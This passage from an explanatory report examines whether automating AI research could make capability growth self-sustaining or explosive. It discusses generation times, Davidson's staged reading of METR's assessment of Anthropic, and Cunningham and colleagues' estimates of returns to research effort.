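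Computing power need not stay fixed. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop sustains acceleration by itself, 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, and 80% for one in which AI also helps to produce more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects research in several sectors with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research, with 5% automation elsewhere, leads to a singularity within six years. Loops that involve factories are slower, however, and a forecast that includes them needs estimates of the returns in every sector.

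### The time it takes to go around the loop

These equations also assume that better AI speeds up research immediately, but a company has to build a model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time, and shows that whether a singularity occurs depends almost entirely on it.

If each turn of the feedback loop takes at least some fixed time, even a second, only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains are. For example, the rule dA/dt = A² produces hyperbolic growth in continuous time but only double exponential growth when applied in steps of fixed length.

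A singularity requires capability to grow without limit over successive generations and the generation times to add up to a finite total. If the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, they add up to 2, so a singularity occurs even if each generation adds only the same small amount of capability. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the total is infinite, and no finite gain per generation is large enough to produce a singularity.

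Shrinking doubling times are no substitute for this test. If every turn of the feedback loop takes six months but multiplies capability by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero without producing a singularity. Generation time therefore has to be observed separately, which has the advantage of requiring only dates and no scale of capability. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report how long their main training stages take.

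He thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. A new way of making chips can take decades, and an improved pretraining run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but the gains from doing so would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same.

Even so, a lower limit on generation time might not show up in the measurements until late. Suppose the first generation takes six months, each generation doubles capability, and each is 10% shorter than the last. Without a limit, capability becomes infinite after 60 months. With a minimum of one month per generation, growth is the same for the first 51 months, by which time capability has grown 262,000-fold. After that, capability doubles once a month. Real loops also overlap, and Ord acknowledges that some have no clear generations to time.

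### Which links the recent evidence informs

In November 2026, Davidson used METR's assessment of Anthropic to examine the loop in three stages.

| Stage | Davidson's view after the assessment |
|---|---|
| Higher capability leads to more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour leads to more total research effort | Slightly stronger; compute may still become a bottleneck |
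| More effort leads to higher capability | A bit stronger |

The first stage changed most because AI seems to have added a great deal of labour while capability rose by only about two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. The third changed because some of the speed-up probably had causes other than AI, so the same effort produced more progress than before. The two changes are linked, because anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up has to conclude that research became more productive, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster.

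The evidence is least informative about the second stage. Progress doubled although training compute grew no faster, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. (In a first version six days earlier, Davidson wrote that it ruled such views out.) But it does not test the more moderate view that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace, a view Davidson finds more plausible. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger models, so a company with fixed compute could not benefit from them. He therefore thinks progress could still either speed up or slow down after full automation.

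Cunningham and colleagues had quantified much the same chain in September, setting the returns ratio at 1 and measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their model, a lasting 15% increase in research effort eventually adds one point to the index. The loop sustains itself if that point raises research effort by more than 15%.

They estimate that the actual increase is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and over roughly that range Anthropic's staff went from no clear benefit to reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. They consider even 9% generous, because the staff probably overestimated the gain and labour is only one part of research effort, but they think the figure has been rising.

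Anthropic's later poll does not clearly support a rise. The average answer tripled between April and October, while Anthropic's own index rose by about 15 points on METR's trend. If the two indices are comparable, the average answer grew by about 8% per point. The conclusion also depends on the returns ratio. If that ratio were 2.1, the highest value implied by the published rates of algorithmic progress, the threshold would fall to 7% and the same 9% would exceed it.

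### The cost of assuming a model

The returns ratio can be estimated while growth is still steady, whereas a growth curve provides evidence of acceleration only once it visibly bends. Splitting the loop into stages also shows where sceptics and believers disagree. However, each stage needs a formula, and the choice of formula can affect the result as much as the data does. Changing one assumption about experiments moved the required returns ratio from 1 to 2, or made it irrelevant.

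Most of these models also keep λ and β constant far beyond the observed range. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could mislead. If a training process has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, the whole process can become at most twice as efficient. Early measurements might show a feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself, although it would soon stall. They call this a growth spurt, and expect AI to be better at some parts of research than others.

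Some of these assumptions can be tested by experiment, unlike the future path of a curve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly give some research teams more labour or more computing power and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI models. They found almost no public data on the share spent running models, which is needed to calculate how much labour AI contributes.
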